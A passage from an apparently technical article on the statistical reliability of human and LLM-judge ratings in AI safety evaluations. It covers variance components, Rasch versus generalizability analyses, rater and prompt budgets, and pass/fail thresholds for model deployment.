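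When each model answers each prompt only once, the model-by-prompt variance has two sources. A model may reliably handle a prompt badly, or it may have produced one bad answer by chance. Verhelst describes the same problem in PISA, the international survey of school students, where four raters marked the same set of answers in a reading test. If a student had a momentary lapse, all four raters saw the same poor answer. For Australian students, the predicted correlation between two raters' marks for the same ten answers was 0.97. The predicted correlation between two separate sittings of the test was about 0.79, assuming that lapses explained nearly all the student-by-question variance. According to Verhelst, PISA's technical report used a formula similar to the one for two raters but interpreted the result as the correlation between two sittings.

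A safety team could easily make the same mistake by assuming that, because raters agree a response is harmless, the model's next answer to the same prompt would be harmless too. To find out, the team has to have people rate several responses per prompt.

### Why 44% on one scale is 87% on another

Yes/no ratings also pose a problem because the size of each variance component depends on the unit. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 responses from four AI models were safe. Each judge rated each response 120 times, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) and eight repetitions. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

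The repetitions made it possible to separate consistent disagreements about particular responses from chance. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that this is impossible with a single yes/no answer per combination. In most human evaluations, each rater sees each response only once, so the response-by-rater variance is part of the residual.

Response-by-judge interaction was the largest component, at 43.9% of the total variance. Messing also fitted a model on the logit scale. The shares below leave out average differences between judges and between temperatures, which is why the first figure is slightly higher:

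| Component | Probability scale | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Response × judge | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Response, within hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard category | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Response × wording | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The difference arises partly because the logit scale stretches probabilities near 0 and 1. If one judge flags a response 0.1% of the time and another flags it 1% of the time, they differ by less than one percentage point but by 2.3 logits. In the middle of the scale, 2.3 logits is the difference between 50% and 91%. When most responses are clearly safe, judges who almost never flag them can still be many logits apart.

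The other reason is that the two scales treat chance differently. On the probability scale, the noise in a yes/no answer has a variance of P × (1 − P), which is almost zero when a judge is nearly certain. On the logit scale, the usual convention fixes the noise variance at π²/3, or about 3.29, however rare flags are. The other components can grow without limit as the judges become more certain, so noise's share of the total shrinks.

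In Messing's data, the fixed variance of 3.29 was only 1.8% of the total, so the total was about 183. Response-by-judge interaction made up about 159 of that, or 87%. A variance of 159 corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 13 logits, enough to take a probability from 50% to more than 99.999%. A set of 120 ratings cannot measure a probability that extreme, because 120 identical verdicts are compatible with a flag rate of either one in a thousand or one in a million. The 87% therefore probably depends heavily on the assumption that the effects follow a normal distribution.

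The largest component is the same on both scales, but the residual falls from second place to fourth. This contradicts Messing's conclusion that the components rank the same on both.

Evaluators should therefore estimate the variance components on the scale they will use to report the result. A violation rate is an average of zeros and ones, so its standard error should come from components on the probability scale. An average harm score from a Rasch model needs components in logits. The percentage of variance due to judges, whether 44% or 87%, is hard to interpret unless the scale is also given.

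Even on the probability scale, the variance components depend on how common violations are. The total variance of a yes/no rating is 0.25 when half the responses are flagged, about 0.056 when 6% are, and about 0.01 when 1% are. A pilot study full of borderline responses therefore cannot predict the precision of an evaluation in which violations are rare. Messing also warns about applying the results to other base rates.

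Because violations are rare, the result also depends on very few responses. The judges were unanimous about most of the 141 responses, and 6% of 141 is about eight. The result also varies with the choice of judges. In a separate check, the interaction made up 60.6% of the variance when the judges were three closed frontier models and 28.3% when they were three open-weight models.

### Missing ratings and negative variances

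The mean-square formulas assume that every rater judged every response. Verhelst says that incomplete tables of people, questions and raters are very difficult to handle, and that the usual solution is to have all the raters judge everything in a random subset. Safety teams could use the linking set they need for a Rasch analysis, but only the part of it chosen at random, because a set chosen to include many borderline responses would exaggerate some of the variances.

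Routine exam marking in the UK is neither fully crossed nor nested. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, handle this by analyzing each question separately with a version of the method that allows for missing ratings. Messing instead used restricted maximum likelihood, which does not need a complete table because it estimates the variances that best explain the available ratings.

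None of these methods can correct for an assignment that gives the strictest raters the most dangerous topics. Evidence about sparse data is also limited. *Does Sparseness Matter?*, a simulation study, points out that earlier comparisons of generalizability theory and the Rasch model used complete, real data, in which researchers could not control the rater effects.

Estimated variances can also come out below zero, although a true variance cannot. This happened to the rater variance in the writing data. The mean square was 16.34 for raters and 17.15 for rater by scale, and each rater had given 3,352 ratings:

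rater variance = (16.34 − 0.41 − 17.15 + 0.15) / 3,352 = −0.0003

The two raters' overall averages differed by slightly less than we would expect just from each being stricter than the other on some scales, so the estimated rater variance was slightly negative. Huebner and colleagues report it as 0.00. Verhelst also describes treating small negative estimates as zero.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models' preferences, also sets negative estimates to zero but identifies each one in the results. It explains that a negative estimate means the design could not separate the facet from noise, not that the facet has no effect. This is a good rule for rater variance, which is often estimated from very few people, because two raters may happen to be equally strict.

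Positive estimates from a few raters are just as uncertain. If three raters give an estimated severity variance of 0.06, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 2.4, even if we know each rater's average exactly and severities follow a normal distribution. With ten raters, it runs from 0.03 to 0.20. If the 0.06 in our example came from three raters, the Φ of 0.41 would be little more than a guess.

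The same problem arises when there are few models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six AI models on four automatically scored safety benchmarks and found a G of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Reporting G or Φ without an interval can make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

### What the Rasch model does differently

*Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* applied both methods to the same ratings. Five raters scored 78 candidates for management jobs at a Chinese company on in-basket tests, which ask candidates to deal with a manager's pile of letters and memos. In the generalizability analysis, differences between candidates made up 53% of the variance, and the residual made up 9%. The other 38% came from the test items, the raters and the interactions.

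The Rasch analysis tested all 390 pairs of rater and candidate for unusual strictness or leniency. It flagged one pair, in which rater 2 appeared 1.28 logits too severe on candidate 21 (t = −2.08). However, about 18 of the 390 pairs would fall outside the usual cutoff of ±2 by chance, so this is not evidence that rater 2 treated the candidate unfairly.

A G study cannot point to a particular rater or candidate in this way. It estimates how large such interactions typically are, which is what an evaluator needs when deciding how many raters to hire. The Rasch analysis can show an evaluator which ratings to check. The main differences are:

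| | Many-facet Rasch model | Generalizability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | A score for each response and a severity for each rater | A variance for each source and a predicted reliability |
| Differences in severity | Removed from the scores | Left in the scores, and counted as error if they affect the decision |
| What counts as error | Random variation around the model's predictions | Everything that would change with new raters or prompts |
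| Interactions | Assumed to be absent unless the analyst adds them | Estimated as part of the variance |
| Unit | Logits | Usually the original rating scale |

The methods also need different rating plans. Linacre's *Generalizability Theory* explains that generalizability theory allows a separate panel of raters at each test centre, whereas the Rasch model needs some overlap between panels. The Rasch model, however, tolerates missing ratings more easily. Linacre's *Generalizability Theory and Rasch Measurement* (1993) notes that the Rasch model also reports improbable ratings individually, while a G study includes them in the residual.

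Supporters of Rasch models think the difference extends to what reliability means. Stahl argues that it should mean reproducing the underlying trait, not making judges give the same raw score. This is a good reason not to count severity as error once the analysis has removed it, but the Rasch model does not always remove it.

In our example with 200 prompts and three raters, every rater judges every response. A Rasch analysis cannot show whether the panel as a whole is too strict, so Φ on the rating scale would stay at about 0.41. Anchoring the raters to reference responses could raise it towards 0.70, the value it would have if the evaluators knew each rater's severity exactly. Correcting for severity helps even without an anchor when some models get more of the strict raters than others, as A and B did.

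Correcting for severity also cannot help much when raters mainly disagree about particular responses. In Messing's data, average differences between judges and between temperatures together accounted for less than 1% of the variance, compared with 43.9% for response-by-judge interaction. A severity correction would therefore have changed few labels. It could still have mattered for the overall violation rate, because that rate was only 6% and the average differences may have amounted to about two percentage points.

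It therefore makes sense to run a small G study before deciding how to correct the scores. If the variance between raters is large, evaluators should estimate each rater's severity and anchor it to a standard. If the interactions are larger, they will gain more from extra raters, or from finding out which responses raters disagree about and why.

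## How many raters and prompts an evaluation needs

A team that can afford 3,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 3,000 responses, or thirty for each of 100. Most teams choose something close to the first option. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) puts the usual number at one to five raters per item and argues that this is often too few. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit of collecting three to five labels to 2008 research on labelling data for machine learning, not on evaluation.

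Published advice conflicts on how many ratings to collect per item. Several simulations support ten to a hundred, while a large study of machine translation supports one. The studies measured different things, so a safety team has to work out which of them resembles its own evaluation.

### Keeping track of who gave each rating

Fifty ratings from one strict rater say less about the average person's view than 50 ratings from 50 people would. Earlier simulations ignored this and treated every rating as independent. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much difference it makes. They built simulated evaluations by drawing from real ratings in three ways:

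- **Crossed:** draw some items, then draw one set of raters and use their ratings of all those items. Each rater's habits carry over from item to item.
- **Within items:** draw some items, then draw raters separately for each one. The habits disappear.
- **Batches:** draw whole batches of items, then draw items and raters within each batch.

They used the first two methods on DICES-350, where every rater judged every conversation. They used the last two on a Stanford dataset of 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The third dataset, D3code, has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. For D3code, they drew raters only within items.

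Each simulated evaluation had three sets of labels. One served as the human "gold" standard. "Model A" was a fresh draw from the same human ratings, and "model B" was another draw with some labels randomly changed, so A was better by construction. To find how many ratings it took to show this, Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 100 ratings per item. They scored the models on eight metrics, including accuracy and mean absolute error. Accuracy is how often a model's most common label matches the gold one. Mean absolute error compares the share of ratings that each label received.

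With 30% of B's labels changed, the smallest budgets that gave a p-value below 0.05 were:

| Data and metric | Ignoring raters' habits | Including them |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (p = 0.020) | 1,000 (p = 0.032) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (p = 0.035) | 2,500 (p = 0.009) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (p = 0.011) | 1,000 (p = 0.034) |

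These p-values are in effect averages over many simulated evaluations. If the scores are roughly normal, the rise from 0.019 to 0.045 means that the share of evaluations that would detect the difference at the 5% level falls from about 90% to about 77%. When B differed less from A, with 20% of its labels changed, accuracy on DICES needed 25,000 ratings if the simulation ignored raters' habits. If the simulation included them, 50,000 ratings were not enough, and the dataset contains only 43,050 overall ratings.

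The fivefold increase for toxicity is approximate. Pandita and colleagues tested budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 but none in between, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

The crossed method may also exaggerate the effect. It resembles the technique in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), which resamples the rows and columns of a table independently. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that this can make the estimated variance about three times too large when ratings vary only with the particular combination of row and column. The simulation also drew separate raters for A and B, so differences in severity between the two panels added noise to the comparison. Those differences would cancel if the same people judged both models. The direction of the finding is still sound, since ratings that share a rater are not independent, but the finding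 does not justify multiplying a budget by five.

### A worse model made of random noise

These simulations treat human ratings as the correct answers and compare each model's labels with them, as in a test of an automatic harm classifier. A human safety evaluation instead uses the ratings as the model's score.

Random noise is also an unusual way for a model to be worse. It damages B's labels a little on every conversation, so almost any conversation can reveal the difference. For three of the eight metrics on DICES, the cheapest successful design in the crossed simulation used 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters and only ten conversations. (Because the simulation drew raters with replacement from a pool of 123, the 100 "raters" were on average about 69 different people.)

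Real models tend to fail on particular prompts. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of prompts, a random sample of ten will contain none of those prompts 82% of the time. A hundred raters would then correctly agree that all ten responses were safe. Even if raters never make a mistake, an evaluation needs about 1,100 responses per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% violation rate from a 4% one.

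*Forest vs Tree* found a more extreme case using the same kind of comparison, but it drew labels from distributions fitted to five datasets and didn't track raters. On one question about job-related tweets, the best design at the smallest successful budget was 500 ratings of a single tweet. One tweet was enough only because the simulation degrades every tweet in a similar way.

The number of ratings needed, and how best to divide them among conversations, also depends on the simulation method. For accuracy on DICES with 30% noise, *Forest vs Tree* needed 1,000 ratings and did best with one rating per conversation. The later study needed 5,000 and did best with 40 per conversation, even when it ignored raters' habits. The main difference is that one study drew ratings from a fitted distribution and the other reused real ratings. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they never collected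 new ratings to check their recommendations, which would have required several large datasets.

### Why the metric matters

*Forest vs Tree* found that accuracy usually did best with one or two ratings per item, while total variation, which compares the full spread of answers, did best with 40 to 240. To see why, suppose 80% of people consider a reply safe. If 30% of B's labels are replaced at random with "safe" or "unsafe", 71% of its labels will be "safe".

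With one label each, A matches the gold label 68% of the time and B 63%. With 101 labels each, the majority label is almost certain to be "safe" for the gold standard, A and B, so both models score 100% and the difference disappears. If a metric instead compares the percentages of "safe" labels, such as 80% with 71%, more ratings make the difference clearer because both percentages become more precise.

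The best number of ratings per conversation may also depend on whether a team wants only to detect a difference or also to estimate its size. For total variation on DICES with 500 ratings, the p-value was lowest with 80 ratings per conversation, but the confidence interval was narrowest with seven.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached similar conclusions for numerical ratings. They fitted distributions to seven datasets and shifted model B's average on each item by a random amount. They conclude that even five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common metrics, and that shifting the budget towards more ratings per item, up to as many as 100, can make a test more sensitive.

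They argue that the Wins metric, which counts how often model A is closer than model B to the gold average, benefits less from extra ratings because small changes in the averages rarely alter which model is closer. Their tables only partly support this. At the two smaller shifts they tested, Wins did best with 100 ratings per item on every dataset that reached significance, except one dataset at one shift.

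The number of ratings needed grows quickly as models become more alike. For mean absolute error on the toxicity data, Homan and colleagues needed 500 ratings when B's averages shifted by up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, 2,000 for shifts of up to 0.1, and 10,000 for shifts of up to 0.05. Halving the difference multiplied the number of ratings by four or five, close to the usual rule that it quadruples. A team therefore can't judge how many ratings are enough until it has decided what size of difference it needs to detect.

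Homan and colleagues point out that their method would need changing for generative models, because raters judge each model's own output. There would be no gold standard, only the ratings each model received. A violation rate is an average of such ratings. If the numbers of ratings and raters stay the same, spreading the ratings over more prompts makes this average more reliable, or at least no less reliable, because it depends less on which prompts the team happened to choose.

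### Single ratings in machine translation

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied a problem closer to comparing chatbots. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators judged each translation, giving nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller evaluations from these data and measured how often a second evaluation agreed with the direction of every significant difference between systems in the first.

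For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once consistently produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. For English–German, rankings were also about twice as stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document as when translators were assigned without this constraint. Riley and colleagues also tried giving each translator the same number of outputs from every system, but from different documents. This cancels out a translator's general strictness but not their reaction to a particular document, and it generally produced less stable rankings than having the same translator judge every version.

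They also tested a simple severity correction, which subtracts each rater's average score and divides by the rater's standard deviation. It helped most when translators had judged different mixes of systems, and often helped only a little when the assignment was already balanced. This fits the earlier example of models A and B, where the error came from giving the strict rater more of one model's responses.

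Disagreement about single items is a poor guide to how well raters can rank models. English–Chinese translators agreed less than English–German translators about how the systems ranked on a single document (average rank correlation 0.29 versus 0.40), but they agreed more over all the documents they shared (0.85 versus 0.69).

Safety teams should check the single-rating advice before adopting it. The study used expert raters, tested no more than two ratings per item, and covered only rankings, not whether a system met a fixed standard. Serious harms are also rarer than translation errors.

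### More raters without more ratings

The number of raters can mean how many people judge each response or how many people work on the whole evaluation. For example, an evaluation can use thirty raters but collect only one rating per response.

Take the five-point harm scale and variances from the generalizability example, with 600 ratings per model. Suppose that raters share the work equally and that whoever judges one model's response to a prompt also judges the other models' responses to it. The formulas for projecting reliability then give:

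| Prompts | Ratings per response | Raters in total | G | Standard error against a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 600 | 1 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 3 | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 600 | 1 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Using 30 raters instead of three improves the result far more than tripling the number of prompts. It requires training more people but adds no ratings. The design with 30 ratings per response is the worst for ranking models because it covers only 20 prompts. It is better than the three-rater designs for judging a model against a limit, because the average severity of 30 raters depends less on which people happen to be chosen.

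Single ratings look best here partly because the table treats new prompts as free. If each new prompt and response has a cost, the best number of ratings per response is approximately:

√(residual variance / model-by-prompt variance × cost of a prompt and response / cost of a rating)

With the variances above, the first ratio is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. If a new prompt and response cost as much as one rating, the formula gives 1.6, so one or two ratings per response are best. If they cost four times as much, it gives 3.2, or about three ratings. Three ratings per response can make sense when people have to write adversarial conversations by hand, as they did for DICES, but can be wasteful when prompts come from a large existing collection.

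Some purposes need several ratings per response, whatever ratings cost. With only one rating each, a team cannot reliably label individual responses or report how sharply people disagree about them. Estimating the rate of rare harms also requires repeated ratings. Suppose 2% of responses break a clear policy, and a typical rater catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. With one rating per response, the team would see a violation rate of about 4.5%, and about two-thirds of the flags would be false. Rating more responses once each would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 4.5% instead of 2%.

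*Budget-Optimized Crowdworker Allocation* proposes having fewer people rate easy cases and more rate difficult ones. A team estimating a violation rate could get extra ratings for every flagged response and for a random sample of those that passed. If it rechecks 100 of 955 passed responses, each of the 100 must count 9.55 times in the final rate. Rechecking only the flagged responses would bias the rate, because it can remove false flags but can't find missed violations.

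### From a pilot to a design

A team can estimate its own variances instead of using someone else's rule. It first needs to give every rater a code that stays the same across batches and rounds, and store that code with each rating, along with the prompt, response, model, criterion and time. Pandita and colleagues could use only three datasets, partly because public datasets often omit this information, and nobody can reconstruct it later.

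The team should then decide how it will use the result and how small a difference would still matter. A yes/no verdict may need less data than a precise figure. For example, *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items for the verdict and notes that adding more mainly makes the score more precise.

The next step is a crossed pilot with raters from the pool that will do the main work. If 12 raters each judge three models' responses to 40 prompts on one criterion, the pilot will produce 1,440 ratings. These ratings can count towards the final evaluation, and the team can add some of the responses to the linking set. If violations are rare, the pilot should include a random sample of ordinary prompts and a separate sample of risky ones. The team can then estimate the variances for each group and weight them by how common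 each kind of prompt is.

A pilot can easily have enough dialogues but too few raters. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) calculated that 200 dialogues with five raters each would give an 80% chance of detecting a reliability as low as 0.06. But five raters are too few to measure how much raters differ in severity, which is much harder than detecting that reliability is above zero.

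The team can then estimate the variance components and compare designs by cost. Messing did this for 360 designs of the safety evaluation with language models as judges. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. The same calculation applies to human raters, though their costs and variances differ. Because a pilot's estimates are uncertain, the chosen design should still be adequate if the rater variances are, say, twice as large as estimated.

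Before paying for the main round, the team should simulate the chosen design using the estimated variances and run the planned analysis on the simulated ratings. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of the simulations. In Messing's simulations of model comparisons, intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because more data narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion. Resampling real ratings is a less exact check. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives the correct variance when raters and items are crossed.

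The simulated check is only as good as the variance estimates, so the team should also test the design on real ratings. A second, separately recruited group of raters can judge responses to a fresh sample of prompts, and the team can check whether the two results differ by about as much as the projected standard errors imply. If the difference is much larger, the pilot missed a source of variation, such as a change in the instructions or in the kind of people recruited, and the team should find it before collecting more ratings.

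## What reliability a deployment decision requires

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its violation rate is under 3%. A rater of average severity would flag 2% of its responses, so the model should pass. If the responses are all broadly similar, a pool of raters one logit stricter than average would report about 5.3%, and the model would be blocked. A pool one logit more lenient than average would report about 0.7%, and would also pass models with true rates of up to 7.8%.

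A much smaller difference can change the verdict. A pool 0.42 logits stricter than average would raise the reported rate to 3%. If rater severities have a standard deviation of 0.7 logits, a team that hires three raters at random will get a pool at least that strict about 15% of the time. With ten raters, the chance falls to about 3%.

Rater severity matters less when few responses are borderline. Suppose 1.8% of the responses are so harmful that nearly everyone flags them (+4 logits), and the rest are so harmless that hardly anyone does (−6 logits). The average rater still flags 2%, but the strict pool now flags 2.4% and the lenient pool 1.8%. Most evaluations probably fall between these two cases, so a team has to look at the distribution of harm scores to know how much its choice of raters matters.

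### Where 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 come from

Researchers often defend a measurement by showing that its reliability is at least 0.70 and citing a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, point out that Nunnally accepted 0.70 only in the early stages of research, to save time and energy, and recommended 0.80 for basic research. For important decisions that depend on a person's exact score, he set a minimum of 0.90 and considered 0.95 the desirable standard. Lance and colleagues found 40 citations of the book for the 0.70 rule in 11 journals between 2000 and 2004. Only four of them concerned early research or the development of a new scale.

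A reliability of 0.90 or 0.95 may not be the right requirement for a release decision, because a reliability coefficient describes error relative to the spread of scores. At 0.90, the standard error of measurement is about a third of the standard deviation of the scores (√0.10 = 0.32). That ratio is informative for an entrance exam, because the spread of applicants' scores is probably similar from year to year, but the spread of AI models' scores depends on which models the team decided to compare.

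For example, suppose an evaluation measures violation rates with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 2² / (2² + 0.5²) = 0.94. If the team instead compares several versions of one model, whose true rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the reliability is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.26, even though the measurement error is the same. This difference in reliability doesn't change how many standard errors a score is from a 3% deployment limit. In either group, a score of 1.5% is three standard errors below the limit, and a score of 2.8% is less than half a standard error below it.

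A developer could even raise the coefficient by adding a very unsafe model to the comparison. When there is only one candidate for release, the coefficient can't be calculated because there is no spread between models. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) makes a related objection about testing people. It calls the 0.80 and 0.90 rules misguided as evidence that a test measures individuals precisely, because that precision depends on the standard error of measurement.

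### Precision at the limit

A deployment decision requires the standard error for models near the limit, because the error changes with the violation rate. With 2,000 independent ratings, the sampling error is 0.3 percentage points for a model with a 2% violation rate and 0.9 points for one with a 20% rate. Averaging the two would overstate the safer model's error.

The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the opposite warning about benchmarks, where high overall reliability can hide poor precision for the best models. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the questions provide little information about how good it is. The Lab recommends choosing questions of the right difficulty. About 160 prompts on which a model fails half the time give as precise an estimate, in logits, as 2,000 on which it fails 2% of the time. But a developer who sets a limit on failures in ordinary use would also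 need to know how failures on the hard prompts relate to failures on ordinary ones.

Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a version of Φ for pass/fail decisions in 1977. It adds the squared distance between the models' average score and the limit:

Φ(limit) = (V(model) + (average − limit)²) / (V(model) + (average − limit)² + absolute error variance)

Φ(limit) equals the ordinary Φ when the models' average is exactly at the limit. It rises as the average moves away from the limit because the decisions become easier, even though the ratings are no more precise. In the earlier example on a five-point harm scale, the variance between models was 0.02, the absolute error variance was 0.0285 and Φ was 0.41. If the models' average were 0.3 points from the limit, Φ(limit) would be 0.79, and at 1 point it would be 0.97.

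The squared gap between the observed average and the limit is usually too large because it includes error in the average. In this example, differences in severity between the three raters contribute an error variance of 0.02. Subtracting that from the observed squared gap of 0.09 lowers Φ(limit) from 0.79 to 0.76.

Φ(limit) also describes a group of models, so it can be high when one of them is right at the limit. For a decision about a single model, it is more useful to report an interval around the violation rate. Suppose ten raters judge 2,000 broadly similar responses, one rating each, and flag 2%. Ignoring interactions, the interval depends on what the team knows about the raters' severity:

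| Uncertainty included | Standard error (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of responses only | 0.16 | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Sampling, and ten raters of unknown severity | 0.27 | 1.2% to 3.4% |
| Sampling, and ten raters checked on reference responses | 0.18 | 1.4% to 2.8% |

The first interval comes from a standard formula and wrongly suggests that the model is clearly under 3%. The second allows for the chance that the ten raters are more lenient than average. For the third, each rater also judges 50 borderline reference responses whose harm the team has already established. These 500 extra ratings reduce the uncertainty about the raters' average severity from 0.22 to 0.09 logits. If their severity turns out to be average, the estimate stays at 2% and the whole interval is below the limit. This works only if the reference scores are right and the raters apply the same standard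 to the other responses.

Messing found that when language models judged safety, the usual standard error was 43% too small because it ignores the choice of judge and the wording of the instructions. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for both. With the corrected standard error, a model that appears to be three standard errors below a limit is only 1.7 below it.

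### Wrong passes and wrong fails

A developer can calculate how often a planned evaluation would reach the wrong verdict. Suppose again that raters judge 2,000 broadly similar responses once each, that severities have a standard deviation of 0.7 logits and that the model passes if the observed rate is under 3%. The true rate is the rate that a rater of average severity would report. The chances of a mistake are:

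| True rate | Mistake | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wrongly failing the model | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 4% | Wrongly passing the model | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| 5% | Wrongly passing the model | 10% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Every column uses the same 2,000 ratings.

The developer can also reduce wrong passes by requiring a lower observed rate. With ten raters, a pass mark of 2.0% limits the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 3% to about 5%. A model with a true rate of 1% would almost always pass, but one with a true rate of 2% would fail about half the time. With 30 raters, the pass mark could rise to 2.2%, and the 2% model would fail about 29% of the time.

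Where to put the pass mark depends on what each mistake costs. If the costs are fixed, the developer should release the model when:

probability that the true rate is over the limit < cost of a wrong fail / (cost of a wrong fail + cost of a wrong pass)

If a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a wrong fail, this probability has to be under 5%; if it is ten times as bad, under 9%. In the example with ten unchecked raters and an observed rate of 2%, the probability is about 6%, assuming that all true rates were equally plausible beforehand on the logit scale. The developer should release the model if the ratio is 10 and hold it back if the ratio is 19. A developer who uses the customary 5% cutoff is in effect choosing a ratio of 19.

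The damage from wrongly passing a model depends on the kind of harm, how far the model exceeds the limit and how quickly the developer can withdraw it. A developer can switch off a hosted chatbot, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Wrongly failing a model does more harm than a delay if users stay on a worse model in the meantime. OpenAI's reviewers found violation rates of 10% for GPT-5 Thinking and 15% for o3, so holding back GPT-5 Thinking for exceeding a limit of, say, 8% could have left people using the more harmful model.

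When the decision is close, the developer can also collect more ratings. In the example, the 500 ratings of reference responses would reduce the probability of being over the limit from about 6% to about 1%, again if the pool turned out to be average. That would justify release at either cost ratio.

### Rare catastrophic responses

A violation rate gives every violation the same weight. If one response in 2,000 contains working instructions for a nerve agent, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the rate, the same as an offensive joke would. A model could give nerve agent instructions in 50 of the 2,000 responses, a rate of 2.5%, and still pass a 3% limit.

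Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can hide serious problems too. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, language models scored chatbots' emotional support from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, but the overall average fell by only 0.32 because the other eight scores hardly changed on average.

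It helps to report the most serious category separately. Yuan and colleagues did this by publishing the distribution of their reviewers' ratings. The violation rate fell by a third between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, while the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by half.

If raters find no catastrophic responses in a sample of 2,000, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is still about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is up to 1,500 in a million similar requests. If raters recognize only 80% of catastrophic responses, the limit rises to 0.19%.

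A random sample may also contain almost none of the situations that matter most. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so 2,000 random messages would include about one. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations selected because they are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary use. A developer that uses such a test needs a separate error limit for it.

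When a response could contribute to a catastrophe, evaluators should read it before applying any statistical correction. If only one rater in five flags it, that rater may be the only one who knows enough chemistry to see that its instructions would work. A majority vote would discard the flag, and a severity correction would discount it if the rater was strict. One credible flag is therefore enough reason for a specialist to review the response.

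Such reviews take little time if the criterion is narrow. Suppose three raters judge each of 2,000 responses, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of them as catastrophic. The specialist would have about six false alarms to read. If each rater wrongly flagged 3%, there would be about 175. When the specialist confirms a flag, evaluators should send the same prompt and close variations to the model many more times to find out how often the model fails.

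### A composite score for five models

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether one composite score could summarize a model's safety. The score covered four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras ran six models directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organize a model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts. One model had no usable sycophancy results, so the main reliability analysis used five.

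G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimated standard deviation between models was 2.6 percentage points, so this G implies an error of about 4.5 points. Most of the random variance (58.8%) came from models doing better on some benchmarks than on others. No human raters took part, so differences in human severity did not cause the low G. If human raters had taken part, those differences could only have added to the error.

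The interval is wide mainly because there were only five models. Its endpoints are also rough, because Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models from those five with replacement, which can produce only 126 different samples. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from using only four benchmarks.

Other analyses of the data gave very different values. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that tolerates missing results, and 0 with the data before exclusions. All three intervals included zero.

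These results do not establish whether the models' ranking would hold up on other benchmarks and scaffolds. G was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the resamples, so the composite is not necessarily worthless. But a developer has no good reason to trust it, and Gringras concludes that it should not decide a release. A larger evaluation might help, but the projected G for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds was only 0.51, and that projection relies on the same uncertain variances.

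The separate benchmark scores may be precise even though G is low, because the analysis treats the four benchmarks as a sample of many that Gringras could have used. A developer that cares about these four can set a limit for each, and should check each scaffold it plans to use. One scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over five models changed by 0.4 points.

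### What OpenAI has published about its raters

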